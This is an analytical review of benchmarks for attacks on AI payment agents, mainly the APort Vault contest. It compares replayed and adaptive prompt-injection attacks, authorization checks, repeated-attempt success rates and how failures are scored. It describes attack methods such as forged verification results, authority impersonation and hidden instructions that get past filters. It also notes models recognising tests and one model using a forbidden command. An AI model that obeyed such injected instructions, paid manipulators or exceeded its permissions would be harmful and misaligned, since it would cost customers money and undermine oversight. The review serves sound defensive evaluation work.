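| 2 | Up to $2,500, to three approved recipients | 938 | None |
| 3 | Up to $500, to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 578 | $500 |
| 4 | Up to $1,000, to one approved recipient, with further caps and a required audit code | 1,293 | $1,000 |
| 5 | None | 853 | $5,000 |

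The models came from eight developers:

- Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5
- OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna
- Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash
- DeepSeek: DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash
- Moonshot AI: Kimi K3
- Z.AI: GLM-5.3
- Alibaba: Qwen3.8 Max
- Meta: Muse Spark 1.3

Uchibeke replayed single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The model, prompt, tool description and settings were the same with and without the check, so the prompt did not reveal whether the check was present.

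The check in these runs was a local copy of the software from the contest server. It agreed with the company's online version on all 100 sampled cases. At Level 4, however, it required a code in the payment's memo that the published policy doesn't enforce, so the Level 4 results apply to a slightly stricter product than the one others can download.

Of the 244,776 planned evaluations, 225,964 (92%) completed. Most of the missing ones, 15,180 of 18,812, were planned as runs with the check. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have no multi-turn runs with the check, and Qwen3.8 Max has only some of them, such as 260 of 709 at Level 1. Each completed combination of attack, model and setup ran only once, so the data doesn't show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

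### 140 unpermitted transfers without the check and none with it

The main comparison uses Levels 2 to 4, where the policy permits some recipients and forbids others. Level 1 permits all recipients, and Level 5 permits none. The Level 5 prompt also tells the model to call the transfer tool and says a guard will intercept the call, so payments at that level don't measure how well the model resists an attacker.

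At Levels 2 to 4, Uchibeke counted 140 unpermitted transfers in 76,842 evaluations without the check, a rate of 0.18%, and none in 69,297 evaluations with it. The two groups contain different runs because many evaluations with the check are missing, so he also compared only matched runs, in which the same model received the same attack in the same replay form both with and without the check. In these 68,970 pairs, he counted 105 unpermitted transfers without the check and none with it.

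The missing runs were not a random sample, so matching matters. The 7,872 unmatched runs without the check produced the other 35 unpermitted transfers, a rate of 0.44%, about three times the rate in the matched runs. A likely reason is that many were multi-turn replays on Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max, all of which sometimes paid after reading a forged verification result. The unmatched comparison favors the check because the check was not tested on some of the hardest cases. The matched comparison removes this advantage, and the check still has no failures.

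Matching can't remove chance, because each pair is two separate runs. In 1,220 of the pairs, the model requested a transfer in one run but not the other. So the check didn't necessarily stop the same 105 transfers that went through without it. The denials are more direct evidence. Across all the runs with the check at these levels, models made 25,640 transfer calls, and the check denied 187 of them, including 148 because the policy forbade the recipient. In a sense, attackers tested the recipient rule 148 times, far fewer than 69,297.

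The zero was also close to inevitable. The scorer records a failure when money reaches a recipient who isn't on the approved list, and the check denies payments to those same recipients, so the count has to be zero if the software works and every transfer passes through the check. Uchibeke similarly calls the zero a property of a correctly configured check applied to a clear rule. The experiment mainly confirms that this implementation worked, and gives an idea of how many payments it had to block.

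That second finding may not hold for real thieves. Any successful payment counted as a win, and the check ran throughout the contest, so at Levels 2 to 4 contestants could win only by getting the agent to pay an approved recipient, such as the bank's own audit address. In the replays without the check, 99.4% of transfer requests at these levels named an approved recipient. A thief would usually want the money sent to an account the bank hadn't approved, and would write attacks to achieve that. Without a check, the rate against such attacks could be well above 0.18%. If so, the case for having a check would be stronger, but the benchmark would be a poor guide to the check's value.

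In Uchibeke, 25,370 of the evaluations with the check at Levels 2 to 4 contained a successful payment, so the check didn't achieve zero failures by blocking everything. In the matched runs, models also requested transfers about equally often without the check (25,362 times) and with it (25,420 times), so the check didn't achieve zero failures by discouraging requests either.

This kind of false success also occurs in other systems. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models as reviewers of proposed actions, using 80 authorized and 80 forbidden requests. In one configuration, no forbidden actions went ahead, but only 10 authorized ones did. The reviewer correctly denied 22 of the forbidden requests. The other 58 were blocked only because the software couldn't read the reviewer's output. After the output format was repaired, 71 authorized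 actions went ahead, and still no forbidden ones did.

Uchibeke's check uses fixed rules, so it should be less prone to that fault. But every request in APort Vault came from an attack, and he says the data can't be used to estimate how often the check would block honest customers. *APEX* (2026) gives some indication of how often this might happen. In its simulated payment system, a spending policy cut total spending from $550 to $400, and 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded. With only 20 to 40 runs per scenario, the test was too small to provide a typical figure, but a deployer would want to know the figure for its own policy.

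### The author's stake in the result

Uchibeke wrote APort Vault alone and founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. He designed the benchmark, ran it and analysed the results. He discloses this as a conflict of interest and offers safeguards against it. He filed his analysis plan and two additions to it before the analysis. A fixed program determines from the tool calls whether an unpermitted transfer occurred, so nobody has to judge individual cases. He also released the completed evaluations, the scoring code and a script that recalculates most of the results.

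These safeguards make it hard to fake or quietly reinterpret the count of 140 against zero, but they do less to constrain the choice of what to count. The count covers payments to recipients outside an approved list, which this check is good at stopping. A seller of software for detecting money mules might have built a benchmark around permitted payments, and the same check would have done badly on it. The released data can't be used to correct for this, because the contest supplied few attacks of other kinds and no honest customers.

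Uchibeke also planned to have people label about 300 evaluations and to compare their labels with the verdicts of two AI judges, but he acknowledges that he didn't complete this work before freezing the data. The labels would not have changed the main comparison, which doesn't use the judges' verdicts, but they would have provided a human check on those verdicts.

No independent team appears to have replicated APort Vault since its release in September 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, cites Uchibeke's March paper as defining authorization before an action. The citation shows some outside interest in the idea, but the taxonomy doesn't test it. Another team could run a useful replication without his company's cooperation by writing its own check from the public specification, collecting attacks from people who win only if money reaches a forbidden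 account, and adding ordinary customers.

### An independent argument for the same design

Uchibeke calls a paper by Zhu and others the closest parallel work and describes it as an independent proposal for policy enforcement in agent payments. His reference list gives the wrong title and authors for it. The paper is *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents' access to business software in general, although some of its examples involve ledgers and transactions. Two of its five authors work at Accentrust, which helps maintain the protocol, so they are independent of APort but have an interest in their own design.

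Zhu and colleagues note that an agent may call the wrong tool, supply the wrong arguments, repeat a request after an error or follow hostile text. They don't think an operator can rely on the model to avoid all of these failures, so they limit what its calls can do. Their protocol puts a gateway on the application's server, and the agent has no direct route to the database behind it. The gateway denies any request its rules don't explicitly allow.

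So far this closely resembles the Open Agent Passport, apart from where the check sits. The larger difference is that a request that passes Uchibeke's check runs at once, while under Zhu and colleagues' protocol, a request to change something normally becomes a draft that a person must approve. An operator can switch on automatic execution for a limited time, and can require the agent to justify high-risk actions. The gateway can also recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result, so an agent that retries after a lost reply doesn't pay twice.

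Human review could catch some of the payments that fixed rules allow, such as a false invoice from an approved supplier. But it would take up much of the time a payment agent is supposed to save. The reviewer may also see a justification that the agent wrote after a conversation with the attacker, so a convincing enough story might fool both the agent and the reviewer.

Zhu and colleagues test whether their software complies with the protocol, including how it handles malformed and abusive requests. They don't measure how often attackers get a bad payment through a model and a gateway together. Their paper supports Uchibeke's choice of where to put the decision, but it doesn't provide a second estimate of the failure rate.

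## The view that only adaptive, repeated attacks give a meaningful rate

Tests of payment agents, with or without a payment check, usually run a fixed list of attacks, but a thief reads the agent's refusal, changes his message and tries again. Once an attack works, he can use it on every customer whose bank runs the same agent. Supporters of the third view therefore think a failure rate means little until people have attacked the system in this way. An agent might fail on only one of 10,000 recorded attacks, but a patient attacker who finds that one will then use only that attack.

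In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this argument about defences for language models in general. They want testers to assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power, as computer security researchers have long done. In their view, testers can't prove by experiment that a defence is secure and can only try very hard to break it and fail.

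### Recorded attacks can't react

A recorded attack is tailored to the system its author was attacking. When Uchibeke replays a contestant's attack on a different model and the model refuses, the run ends, although the contestant would probably have tried again.

Replaying all of a contestant's messages to a new model doesn't recreate the original conversation. Suppose a contestant claims to be an auditor, the agent asks for a case number, and the contestant answers that it is 4471, "as you asked". The new model might respond to the first message by offering to look up a balance. The recorded second message would then supply a case number that the model never requested. The model may find this suspicious or just confusing, and if it refuses, the refusal is weak evidence of how it would have handled a live impostor.

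Uchibeke's results are consistent with this problem. The attacks with forged verification results didn't depend on the model's replies. Without the payment check, Uchibeke counted 111 unpermitted transfers in 1,441 multi-turn replays of these attacks, and 1 in 532 single-turn replays. Most other attacks gained little from the extra messages. Claims of authority, for example, produced 13 unpermitted transfers in 17,666 multi-turn replays and 5 in 18,885 single-turn replays. Persuasion depends on answering objections, and the recorded messages may not have addressed the ones the models raised. Or persuasion may just not work very well on these models.

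### 74.6% in the live contest and 10.9% in replays

APort Vault offers one direct comparison between live attacks and replays. At Level 1, contestants won 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) against the live agent. When Uchibeke replayed the Level 1 attacks without the check, the models requested a transfer in 2,127 of 19,594 evaluations (10.9%). A win at this level may not be a failure, however, since the policy permitted payments to anyone.

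The gap does not come from what was counted or from whether the check was running. The live figure counts successful payments and the replay figure counts requests, but Uchibeke also reports that 586 of the 788 live attempts (74.4%) produced a request. The check was running in the contest, but replays with the check running had a request rate of 10.7%, almost the same as replays without it.

Other differences are harder to dismiss:

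- **Models:** The contest agent used one unnamed frontier model. The replays used 14 models, whose request rates at Level 1 ranged from 0.0% to 42.4%. GPT-6 Astra had the zero, partly because its provider's filter blocked 66 of its evaluations before the model saw the message.
- **Unit:** A live attempt counts once, and the median attempt had two turns. In the replays, each of 709 attacks counts up to 28 times, once for each model in single-turn form and once in multi-turn form. The single-turn replays leave out any build-up.
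- **Selection:** The 709 attacks aren't exactly the 788 attempts, because Uchibeke removed some and collected others later. Contestants also chose their own level and could reuse whatever had worked on that agent.

The removed attempts can't explain much. If the two sets otherwise match and all 79 removed attempts were wins, contestants would still have won with 509 of the 709 attacks, or 72%. The choice of models probably explains more, although even the most compliant of the 14 fell well short of the live rate.

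Chance may also account for some of the gap. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition, and many failed against the same model they had beaten before. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If the contest attacks are similarly unreliable, many of the 588 successful ones could have failed when replayed on the live model itself, even if neither the model nor the messages had changed.

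A prediction of the live contest's rate based on the 10.9% would have been wrong by a factor of about seven. That is a good reason not to treat a replayed rate as a live rate, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from contestants adapting. Uchibeke doesn't report the two tests needed to find out, which are replaying the attacks on the original model and then inviting new contestants to attack the 14 newer ones.

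Replays can also give higher rates than live attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once in the competition and ran them on all the models. The replays succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% for live attempts, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5%. A replayed rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester saved, and Uchibeke, unlike Dziemian and colleagues, also saved the ones that failed.

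### How the odds grow with each attempt

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding with one attempt, 9.6% with 10 and 63.4% with 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts, which raises the true rate above the estimate. Differences in difficulty between targets have the opposite effect. For example, if the agent always pays the thief in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, a single attempt at a random scenario has a 1% chance of success. A hundred attempts at that same scenario still have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once, far below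 the formula's 63.4%. If the attacker doesn't learn between attempts, differences in difficulty can only lower the average success rate below the formula's estimate.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used the AgentDojo benchmark and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff chose five goals an attacker might have, such as obtaining a login code or running a malicious program, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate over 25 would have been nearly 100%.

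In its system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests, Anthropic now reports some prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The table compares such results with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate. The Anthropic figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

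| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo goals | 57% | 80% at 25 | over 99.9% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
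| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% | Schneier on Security |

The measured rate is below the formula's value in every row, which suggests that some scenarios resist almost any number of attempts. But the one-attempt rate is a poor guide to how often persistent attackers succeed, since for Opus 5 the chance of at least one success was ten times as high after 15 attempts as after one.

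At 15 attempts on the same benchmark, the attack success rate was 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published these numbers in its card for Opus 5, although the security company Gray Swan made the benchmark. OpenAI's card for the older GPT-5.2 included no rates across repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat.

Results also depend on the software around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In one test without safeguards, Anthropic found attack success rates of 3.70% for Opus 5 with extended thinking and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. The order reversed over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. A bank that builds its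 own agent shouldn't assume that no attacks will succeed or that the models will rank in the same order.

The bank has some control over *k*. If it locks a customer out after five suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only a 4.9% chance of succeeding before the lockout. The lockout helps less if the attacker has a hundred accounts, or if he plants his text in invoices that many customers will ask their agents to read.

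### Attackers who study the defence

CAISI also tested attacks tailored to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed the attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measured them on office tasks they had held back. The best standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments, including the bank. Tailoring raised the success rate by much more than the 23 percentage points gained from trying the same attack 25 times, though the repetition test used different goals, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

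Nasr and colleagues did something similar to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the 12 was spotlighting, the defence that *aiAuthZ* tried on 20 pairs per model. Fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and a similar prompt-based defence, while an adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the 12 were filters that try to detect hostile text. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

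Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while in every case at least one participant succeeded. The failure of an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that people would fail too.

These percentages are failure rates per case, not per attempt. The automated attackers had many tries at each case and a large computing budget, and against the filters they could see how confident the filter was. A rate of 96% means that an attacker with these advantages found a working message in 96% of cases. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. A bank would want to know that, because a thief may not attempt a $400 theft that takes a week of computing.

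The results also provide little evidence about payment checks that follow fixed rules. All 12 defences relied on a language model or a trained classifier to respond correctly to text, so a better attack text could defeat them. A check that never reads the text doesn't have this weakness. If it works as intended, the chance of a payment to a forbidden recipient is zero on each attempt, so the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. An adaptive attacker would have to find a bug or settle for payments that the rules permit.

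The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed comes closest to giving a per-attempt rate for adaptive human attackers. Gray Swan ran it with a prize pool of $40,000, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They hid instructions in data that an agent would read, such as an email or a product review. They saw how the agent responded and could revise the text and try again. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also didn't reveal it.

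The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet they succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Either figure for Opus 4.5 could mislead a deployer who saw it alone, since the 0.5% might make the model seem almost immune and the 13 of 37 might make it seem nearly useless.

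Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone who hides text in a real bank transfer usually has neither advantage. But "upper bound" seems too strong, since criminals with more money or time might do better than the contestants. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* claims more modestly that such contests give a better idea than fixed tests of how defences will hold up against real adversaries.

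### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to catch

Even an adaptive test makes a limited number of attempts, while a deployed agent may read millions of messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures in deployment from a much smaller test. They define a message's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the bad behaviour.

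A few messages with a high chance of making the agent fail can account for most of the danger. Suppose 999 attacks each work once in 100,000 tries and one attack works once in 20. A tester who runs each attack once has a 94% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who finds the most effective attack and sends it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

To forecast how bad the worst message will be in a larger deployment, Jones and colleagues take these steps:

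1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each message in a test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as one message in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

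As a simplified example, suppose the best attack in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. A straight line through those two points predicts that the best in 10,000 will work 4.6% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13%, though the tester never sees those attacks. The forecast relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, that the tails of many distributions approach a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and give reasons for expecting it here.

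They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

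The biggest problem for payment agents is that the method assumes deployment messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, but a thief who changes his message after each refusal deliberately moves away from that distribution. The method might give a bank a decent forecast of what a million copies of familiar scams would do, but a poor forecast of what a newly invented scam would do.

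APort Vault can't supply the data for such a forecast, because Uchibeke ran each attack only once per model and setup. Running 1,000 attacks 100 times each on one model would take 100,000 evaluations, fewer than half the number he completed. But 100 repeats can't measure probabilities much below 1%. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by calculating the model's probability of producing a particular output, but an outside tester can't always obtain that probability.

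### Contest prizes, leaked prompts and models that recognize tests

A live contest measures only the attacks that its entrants try. Uchibeke says his contestants were neither ordinary users nor comparable to state-backed attackers. Most of the prize money was for Level 5, which also attracted more of the long, persistent attempts, so the most determined contestants may have spent their time on the level that nobody could win. The low rate of unpermitted transfers at Levels 2 to 4 may partly reflect the smaller prizes there. A working attack on a real bank's agent could be worth far more than the $1,000 prize at Level 4.

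Uchibeke found that 36 prompts, used in 86 attempts, matched text that was visible during the contest, and from 11 April a replay service may have exposed others. Late contestants who copied earlier ones made little difference to the results. Removing the 99 attacks from outside the launch week changed the rate of unpermitted transfers at Levels 2 to 4 without the check from 0.182% to 0.185%.

That calculation doesn't account for whether the models had already seen the attacks. A developer could have trained a model on online discussion of the contest, and the model might then refuse a familiar attack but fall for a reworded one. Uchibeke can't rule this out. The problem is likely to get worse because he has published the attacks, and future models may be trained on them. He included a marker string in the dataset so that people can tell a model was trained on it if the model repeats the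 string, but a model could learn from the attacks without doing so.

Gray Swan published only 95 of its successful attacks. All 95 were against Alibaba's Qwen model, and none had worked on any closed-source model. Gray Swan also gave AI companies the attacks on their own models, for research into resistance. A company that trains on those attacks may improve its scores on similar tests faster than its resistance to new attacks.

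A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In a simulated bank, it might be unusually careful, or it might treat the money as fake and pay, so the measured rate could be too low or too high. Testers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be an evaluation", but these are unreliable. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than its recent predecessors, for reasons the company doesn't fully understand. Its analysis of the model's internal activity still found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader. In one case these signs appeared during internal use outside training, when Opus 5 used a forbidden command to fetch a web page, which suggests that a model can misjudge whether it is being tested.

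Uchibeke doesn't claim to know why any model complied or refused. Researchers could investigate by running the same attacks in several versions of the simulated bank, some with obviously invented names and balances and others with realistic ones, and checking whether the rate changes.

### What fixed replays do better

Defenders of fixed replays can point out that adding a payment check in an adaptive test also changes the attacks, because a live attacker sees different refusals and writes different messages. If fewer attacks succeed, the check may have worked, or the second group of attackers may have been less skilled. Uchibeke's matched comparison avoids this problem because the attacker's skill can't differ between the two conditions.

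Fixed replays are also much easier to reproduce. Another team can run the same 4,371 attacks on a new model and check each score, whereas a second contest would differ from the first because returning contestants will have learned from it and different people may enter. Adaptive results are hard to compare even within one study. Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defences, and Dziemian and colleagues say that effort varied across models and that a few skilled participants had a large influence.

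The same competition gives some evidence that replays are useful for ranking models. The live attempts and the replays of winning attacks gave very different rates but broadly the same order, with the Claude models the most resistant in both. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the live competition but not in the replays. How well a replay ranks models also depends on where its attacks came from. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A bank that tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will probably see a reassuring score even if the strong model is unsafe.

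A tester could get some of the advantages of both methods by randomly assigning new attackers to a system with or without the check and giving each the same number of attempts. With enough attackers, the two groups would be similar on average even without matched pairs, and each attacker could still adapt. This test would cost far more than a replay and would need hundreds of attackers to measure a low rate, so it makes most sense for a system that has already passed a replay.

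## Which event counts as a failure

Testers have to decide which runs count as failures, whether the attacks are recorded or live, and that decision can change the failure rate more than the choice of model does. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) scored the same 258 recorded attack runs twice. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted gave a rate of 21.7%. Also checking the values in the call, such as the recipient's address, gave a rate of 1.2%.

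The gap arises because legitimate tasks often need the same tool as the attack. Suppose a customer asks the agent to pay her rent, and the agent also reads a hidden instruction to pay a thief. If it ignores that instruction and pays the rent, it has still used the transfer tool, so scoring by tool name would record a theft. Shaw's agents worked with email, files and a database, but the same error is easy to make with a payment agent that has only one tool for moving money.

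The number of trials can be wrong too. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the attacker's text never reached the agent in 39 of 43 attacks, yet all 43 counted as trials.

### Five events in one evaluation

Uchibeke records five events in APort Vault and keeps them separate:

- Transfer request: the model calls the transfer tool.
- Successful payment: the mock bank carries out the transfer.
- Policy decision: the authorization check allows or denies the request. This event exists only in runs with the check.
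- Recipient on the allowed list: the money goes to someone the level's policy permits.
- Unpermitted transfer: a successful payment goes to a recipient the policy does not permit.

The table gives the results for Levels 2 to 4. Each row counts an evaluation once, no matter how many transfers the model requested in it, except for the policy decisions, which count calls.

| Event | Without the check (76,842 evaluations) | With the check (69,297 evaluations) |
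|---|---|---|
| Transfer request | 28,543 (37.1%) | 25,527 (36.8%) |
| Successful payment | 28,521 (37.1%) | 25,370 (36.6%) |
| Policy decision | Not applicable | 25,453 calls allowed, 187 denied |
| Recipient on the allowed list | 28,380 (36.9%) | 25,370 (36.6%) |
| Unpermitted transfer | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |

A tester who counted requests as failures would report a rate about 200 times as high as one who counted unpermitted transfers. The first tester would also find that the check does almost nothing, while the second would find that it stops every failure.

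Counting calls instead of evaluations also changes the numbers. The 187 denied calls came from 172 evaluations, 15 of which also contained a successful payment. At Level 5, where the policy permits no payments, the check denied 9,385 calls in 4,960 evaluations because models often tried again after a denial.

Uchibeke's definition of an unpermitted transfer is also narrower than the policies, because it depends only on the recipient. In the runs with the check at Levels 2 to 4, the check denied 13 calls for breaking a limit and 9 for lacking an audit code. Without the check, such a payment to an approved recipient would presumably have gone through, and the scorer would not have counted it as a failure. If the ratio of these payments to payments to forbidden recipients were the same as among the denials, they would add roughly 20 to the 140.

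### What the Level 4 figures measure

Level 4 accounted for 97% of the requests made without the check. Of the 34,972 level 4 evaluations run without the check, 27,757 (79.4%) contained a request and 25 (0.07%) contained an unpermitted transfer.

The request rate is high because the Level 4 prompt tells the agent to process transfers that have an approved recipient, an amount within the limit and a valid audit code. The account history shows earlier transfers to the approved address with valid codes, and a verification tool confirms the address. An attacker who asks for another such payment is asking for something the operator told the agent to do. In single-turn replays without the check, 809 of the 1,293 attacks led all 14 models to make a request, and all of those runs ended in a payment to the approved address.

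The 79.4% figure is therefore not the rate at which attackers manipulated the models, and neither is 0.07%. Suppose a contestant poses as an auditor, invents an urgent reconciliation and gets the agent to send $900 to the approved address. The agent has acted on a lie and paid money that nobody owed, but the scorer records a permitted payment. Uchibeke rejects both readings and says he didn't judge the requesters' intent or whether their stated purposes were real.

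To measure manipulation, a tester would need to know what the agent does without the lie, but APort Vault doesn't pair requests that contain a lie with plain versions of the same requests. For example, the tester could ask for a payment plainly, with no audit code, and then ask for the same payment with a story about being the auditor. The story probably worked if the agent refuses the plain request but pays after the story, and it made little difference if the agent pays about equally often in both cases.

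### A success in March that was no failure by September

Uchibeke changed his definition of a failure between his two papers. *Before the Tool Call*, the March paper, reported a 74.6% success rate at Level 1. Those successes were contest wins, which required only a completed payment, even though the policy let the agent pay anyone.

In the September paper, Uchibeke calls Level 1 transfers correct behaviour and leaves them out of his main count. By that standard, the 74.6% falls to zero or very close to it. The exact figure is uncertain because seven wins came before the check was fully connected and have no policy decisions.

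The later definition is better for testing a payment check, since a check that allows a payment its policy permits is working correctly. The March figure is still useful to a deployer, because at Level 1 the model's own judgement was almost the only obstacle to paying a stranger. It measures how readily one model paid people who were trying to get money out of it, not how often anyone broke the bank's rules.

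### Attempted and realised harm

When a check blocks bad requests, testers have to decide whether a blocked request counts as a failure. For *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank to separate attempted violations from completed ones. The bank's policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the cap.

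The experiment tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both old by 2026 standards. Each model received the same 250 requests, 50 in each of five categories, in three setups, for a total of 1,500 runs. In the first setup, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the software recorded violations but let them complete. In the third, it had the tool, but the software blocked violations. The requests contained no attacks, although some used pressure or confusing wording. The table shows how often the models attempted or completed a violation when they had tools.

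| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In the text-only runs, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. Mistral did so in 2% to 18% of runs in three categories, so the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly is too strong. Even so, a tester who only asked Llama about the rules would have badly misjudged how it would act when given a transfer tool.

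Yu and colleagues also compare attempts with completed violations. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a violation 82% of the time and completed one 41% of the time. They conclude that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. But they say they measured completed violations in the setup that blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the gap. The gap may arise because both percentages are out of all 100 of Llama's runs with tools in this category. Half of those runs were in the blocking setup, where no violation could complete, so the completion rate would be half the attempt rate even if Llama behaved the same way in both setups.

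The distinction between attempted and completed violations is still useful, whatever produced those two numbers. When a working check blocks violations, a tester who counts only completed ones will find none, even if the model tries to break the rules in most runs. Completed violations show what the deployer loses while the check works, and attempts give some idea of what would happen if somebody misconfigured it.

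A simple check can also miss some attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asked for a $2,000 transfer. The agent made two $1,000 transfers in the setup that allowed violations, and requested the full $2,000 in the blocking setup. A check that doesn't keep running totals would allow the two smaller transfers, so a count of denied calls would miss the split payment.

### Losses from payments that follow the rules

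An approved supplier can overcharge without getting the agent to break a rule. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) gives the example of a seller with the correct domain name and payment address who delivers a real service but charges 30% more than the listed price. APort Vault's scorer would not count this as a failure.

The benchmark by Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, tests software that tries to detect such losses. It has 20 classes of fraud, six of which involve a seller who is who it claims to be. They generated the traffic using statistics from 1,068 real settlements and 1,647 service operations. They set their detectors' thresholds using only honest sessions, aiming to flag at most 10% of them. The detectors flagged 6.5% of new honest sessions.

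The detectors did no better than chance on 8 of the 20 classes. They flagged only 3% of overcharging sessions, less than half the rate at which they flagged honest ones. In this market, 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quote. The fraudulent sellers added 15% to 70%, so most of them were hard to distinguish from honest sellers whose prices had risen. Catching more of them would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

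Other classes were easy to detect, such as retry farming, in which a seller profits from duplicate charges. The detectors caught every case, but the same signal also fired in 410 of 411 sessions where an agent had paid twice by accident. In the generated traffic, about a fifth of payments fail, agents retry most of them, and 65% of the retries pay twice. A count of successful attacks would leave out these accidental losses, although the customer loses the money either way.

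The detectors flagged only 6% of sessions in which somebody had changed the payee. An allowed-recipient rule could stop most of those payments if the new payee wasn't on the list. The two methods therefore seem to complement each other, and a benchmark built around the losses one method catches would make the other look poor.

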